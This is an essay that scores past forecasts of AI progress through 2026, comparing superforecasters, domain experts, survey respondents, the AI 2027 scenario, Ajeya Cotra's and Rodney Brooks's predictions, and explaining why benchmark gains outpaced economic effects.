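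Unlike these questions, many questions about the distant future of AI depend on a condition, such as what would happen if governments slowed development. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still think they are weaker than top superforecasters on such questions. Separating causes from coincidences is even harder. For example, if governments slowed AI because it had become dangerous, slowdowns would be associated with more disasters even if they prevented some. To study this, the institute uses *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

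Forecasters, both human and AI, have been especially bad at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September. Since AI systems learn from what people write, they may reproduce the experts' caution. If so, their agreement with human forecasters adds little evidence.

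There is also no long record to judge them by. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that in one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Skill at forecasting months ahead may not carry over to forecasting 25 years ahead. Researchers could test this without waiting until 2050 by training a model only on text written before some past date and asking it to predict the following 25 years, much as Hassabis proposes to test for scientific genius. But a model that did well on this test could still be wrong about AI.

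## How the forecasts have scored so far

Some forecasts about AI have come due and can now be checked against what happened. The usual measure for a forecast that states a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains that a forecaster who is certain scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

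Because the Brier score squares each error, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, but a worse score of 0.30 if she says 100%. Musk and Altman gave no probabilities in their posts of December 2022, so those posts can't be given Brier scores.

### Forecasts made just before ChatGPT

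The Forecasting Research Institute's first tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 with known answers. Three of those 38 were about the scores AI would reach on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages.

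The table shows the probability each group gave to the result AI actually reached. The Brier scores treat each result as an event that either happened or did not.

| Test | Domain experts | Brier score | Superforecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Mean | | 0.50 | | 0.77 |

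Both groups did worse than someone who always said 50%, but the comparison is a little unfair to them. The participants forecast a range of possible scores, and the event in the table was defined afterwards, using the actual result. If the percentages are the chances they gave to a score at least as high as the real one, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's percentages would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and her Brier score would average one third. The experts' 0.50 is not far above that, while the superforecasters' 0.77 is much worse. Scores on the three tests also rose for much the same reasons, so the three misses are closer to one surprise than to three independent ones.

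A fourth question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, so their Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84.

The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate.

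Neither kind of individual forecaster did better than predicting that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which favours these simple predictions. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat predicting that the trend would continue.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

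Two years later, forecasters who followed AI closely were much better at predicting AI test scores. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far sooner than most AI researchers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

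| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard problems with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

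The forecast for FrontierMath looks almost perfect, but some people answered after OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for 2025 was so low that o3 exceeded it within weeks, by the end of 2024.

The forecasts were furthest off on hacking, the danger Altman had named in 2022. Some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, because high scores would attract scrutiny. Others noted only that the test was hard, without extrapolating from the existing trend.

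The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for models' ability to act autonomously, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The respondents' mean Brier score is 0.26, about the same as if they had answered 50% each time, and most of the error comes from the weapons question. Many respondents doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic scientific training.

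Their revenue forecasts were further off. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

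A more mixed group of experts was slower to anticipate progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel forecast scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, though, so GPT-5.2 needed to solve five to reach that score, and one more or one fewer would have changed it by nearly seven percentage points.

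### Progress in 2026

Todd scored his own predictions alongside those of other groups. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to be about three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looks about right. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

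He has made only five formal forecasts himself. Three were within the range he had given, and two were much too slow. He had also argued publicly in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, which could make him more likely to notice when slower forecasts failed. But most of the results he cites are public numbers, and he marks down his own early forecasts along with everyone else's.

One of his explanations is that people extend a curve as if it were a straight line. When a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, they may expect 6% next. If the score is doubling, the next figure is 8%, then 16% and 32%. The doubling must slow as the score approaches 100%, but a forecaster who adds the same number of points each time will guess much too low for most of the rise.

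### The largest miss

The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, it came 21 months after the survey instead of about 30 years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

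People who studied forecasting did not do much better. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) puts the same experts' figure for 2040 at 60%. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". In June 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was still December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which adds some delay.

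The gap between solving hard problems whose answers are known and having new ideas turned out to be small, at least for problems where a proof can be checked. Todd had expected a wide gap, which was sensible in 2024, when there was little evidence either way. A language model could have learned the methods needed for FrontierMath and still been unable to invent a new one.

AI systems have improved quickly at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, the systems that reached gold-medal level all failed to solve the hardest problem. In July 2026, several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, in which the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra checked ten predictions she had made in January.

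Her list is useful because it includes ordinary tasks as well as mathematics. In each of five fields, she had named one task she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and another she gave a 20% chance. By mid-August AI had solved the hardest Olympiad problem and finished a *Pokémon* game about as well as a ten-year-old, and it could probably make a simple story game. It had also produced mathematics good enough for a leading journal, although people doubted that it could write the paper unaided. Nobody had documented an AI organising a child's birthday party for 20 guests from start to finish, and AI was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100.

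Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. By a simple count, her predictions were closer than that, because her probabilities add up to five successes by the end of December and about four had happened after a little over seven months. The count does not show how uneven progress was, with mathematics far ahead of her predictions but organising events not.

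### Two scenarios by the same forecaster

Kokotajlo and his colleagues prefer to write a detailed scenario of the future and then compare it with events. For each measurable prediction in *AI 2027*, they later calculated the pace of progress relative to the scenario. An advance that took nine months instead of the predicted six, for example, had a pace of 67%. The overall pace for 2025 was about 65%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). At that rate, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than occurring in 2027 as predicted.

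The 65% figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the group averaged within categories first. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The group also found an error in a graph it had published with the scenario. Time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace shown on the faulty graph, but at 104% of the pace the group's model implied. To its credit, the group reported both, but a reader can't treat 65% as a precise measurement.

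The clearest failure was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario also exaggerated how much AI was speeding up research, partly because it started from too high an estimate for early 2025. Its revenue forecast was slightly too low, at $18 billion a year, while OpenAI reached about $20 billion. By September 2026 the gap had widened, with Anthropic earning about $65 billion against the scenario's $38 billion for the largest AI company. Todd puts the overall pace of progress by then at 70 to 90% of the scenario's.

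Kokotajlo and his co-authors pushed their forecast dates back during 2025. In early 2026, he brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

His earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is a harder test because he wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He reviewed it with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He expected chatbots with hundreds of millions of regular users, training runs costing more than $100 million, and American restrictions on chip exports to China, which came two years sooner than he predicted. For 2025, he predicted that developers would lose interest in simply making models bigger and would let them work for longer and in groups before answering.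 He also wrote that AI would not yet have raised economic growth.

Kokotajlo's essay described AI-driven censorship and persuasion splitting Americans into separate versions of the internet by 2026. This has not happened, though he says the real influence of automated accounts is hard to measure. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He also thought developers would make agents by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*. They used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead.

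The essay is impressive, but it is famous because it held up. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and those whose predictions failed get little attention. Kokotajlo says he was lucky to get some of the years exactly right. He also gave no probabilities for the events, so nobody can calculate how much credit he deserves for each.

### Deadlines that passed

In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. On any ordinary reading he was wrong, since AI could not do everything a capable adult does at work, even though it already knew more facts than any person. Five months before the deadline, the best systems could not solve an Olympiad problem that a few teenagers solved.

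In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Neither prediction came true on time across the software industry. Even if they had, counting lines of code would exaggerate the change, since programmers also decide what to build, review the result and take responsibility when it fails. Kokotajlo uses a much stricter test, which is whether a company would give up its engineers before its AI.

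Anthropic also predicted powerful AI, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027, which is only weeks or months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the prediction in testable form and gave it about a 6% chance, while crediting Anthropic for making a prediction at all. Results in mathematics have been better than most people expected at the time, but the prediction requires similar ability in most fields.

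Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what he and most forecasters had expected. Those who thought mass unemployment was imminent were wrong. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey had expected job losses to make the public much more worried about technology by the end of 2025.

AI may be having smaller effects that are hard to separate from other causes. People with a year's experience or less made up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2025, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some members of the institute's panel blamed AI and others pointed to the wider economy, though both could have contributed.

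### A sceptic who keeps score

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, has the longest public record among the sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" a given year, that some would happen by a given year, and that a few would not happen in his lifetime.

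A month after ChatGPT's release, Brooks (2023) counted 14 of his predictions as entirely accurate and one as too pessimistic. He also noted that none of the million robotaxis Musk had promised for 2020 existed yet. Three years later, he judged that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). For example, he had thought that as early as 2025 a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van to inside a front door, but he knows of none that has.

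He can claim some credit for his 2018 forecast that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published the key ideas. The paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, had appeared in 2017. But he admits he had no idea the next big thing would be language models, and as late as 2022 he thought it might be a hybrid of neural networks and explicit rules.

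This record was easier to achieve than it looks. A forecast of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Most proposed inventions fail to arrive in any given year, so a person who always predicts delay will usually be right, just as the rule that nothing would change beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. The same caution applies to *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, in which Marcus counts 16 of his 17 confident predictions for 2025 as correct. To show skill, a sceptic also needs to predict what will happen and by when.

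Brooks also has to decide how to score a prediction when its meaning shifts. Waymo's taxis have no driver, but remote staff help them when they get stuck, so he does not consider them the driverless cars that companies promised. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks 2026) nevertheless counts them as driverless when scoring his prediction that 50 large American cities would not have driverless services before 2028. Waymo had reached only five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he marked the prediction correct 18 months early. Counting the taxis was fair because it made his prediction harder to fulfil. His claim that no chatbot yet keeps long-term context is more debatable, because ChatGPT has been able to save notes about its users since 2024.

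His best predictions are about physical work, and they support LeCun's view that robots are behind. They hardly cover mathematics, coding or hacking, where the optimists' forecasts were most accurate or even too cautious.

### Why test scores ran ahead of the economy

A new model can raise a test score on the day it comes out, but it can raise output across an economy only after companies buy it, connect it to their records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and reorganise jobs around it. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people confuse four speeds. Research ideas take 10 to 20 years to mature, then improve every few months. Excitement spreads even faster. Software usually takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, he says, and reshaping an economy takes over 50.

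Large improvements on individual tasks are also hard to see in total output. Suppose the 5.7% of work tasks that AI assisted at the end of 2025 took up 5.7% of working time, and AI halved the time they needed. Workers would save 2.85% of their time, enough to raise output by about 2.9%. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that would add less than one percentage point a year to growth, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of changes in interest rates, trade and government spending.

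AI research has the same problem on a smaller scale. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI doubles its speed, the whole project goes only 1.33 times as fast, because waiting for experiments to run takes as long as before. People may also misjudge the speed-up. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that AI had doubled their coding speed. Both results could be accurate, since the people and tools were different, but only METR timed the work.

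A forecaster can underestimate AI's progress on tests and still overestimate how much AI will change the world, because they may assume that the rest of the economy will adjust as soon as AI has a skill.

Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, because almost everyone underestimated it. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion a year in July 2026, when superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December. This fits poorly with Brooks's 20-year rule, which comes from software such as Unix that people had to install and learn. ChatGPT reached people through phones and browsers they already had. When a reader suggested that technology now spreads faster, Brooks replied that this was the old mistake of thinking "this time is different". The revenue suggests that the reader had a point about adoption. It is weaker evidence about the wider economy, since a company can pay for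 AI long before the AI makes it more productive.

### From 18 months to several decades

Forecasters who were right about 2025 and 2026 have earned some trust about 2027, but it is less clear how far that trust should extend to 2050. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried they were about any of the long-term risks, including the risk from AI.

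Similarly, respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate in their 2025 forecasts as those who expected it later. People could agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. That is the main disagreement between *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. If people on both sides predict the same score, that result gives them no reason to switch views.

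Small errors in the doubling time also matter more as forecasts extend further. Suppose one forecaster thinks time horizons double every six months and another thinks every seven. After 18 months their predictions differ by a factor of 1.35, which is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, so both would seem right. After ten years the first forecast is about seven times the second, and after twenty years it is more than 50 times. Both forecasts assume steady doubling, but a shortage of chips or electricity could slow it, and AI that improves itself could speed it up.

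The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.
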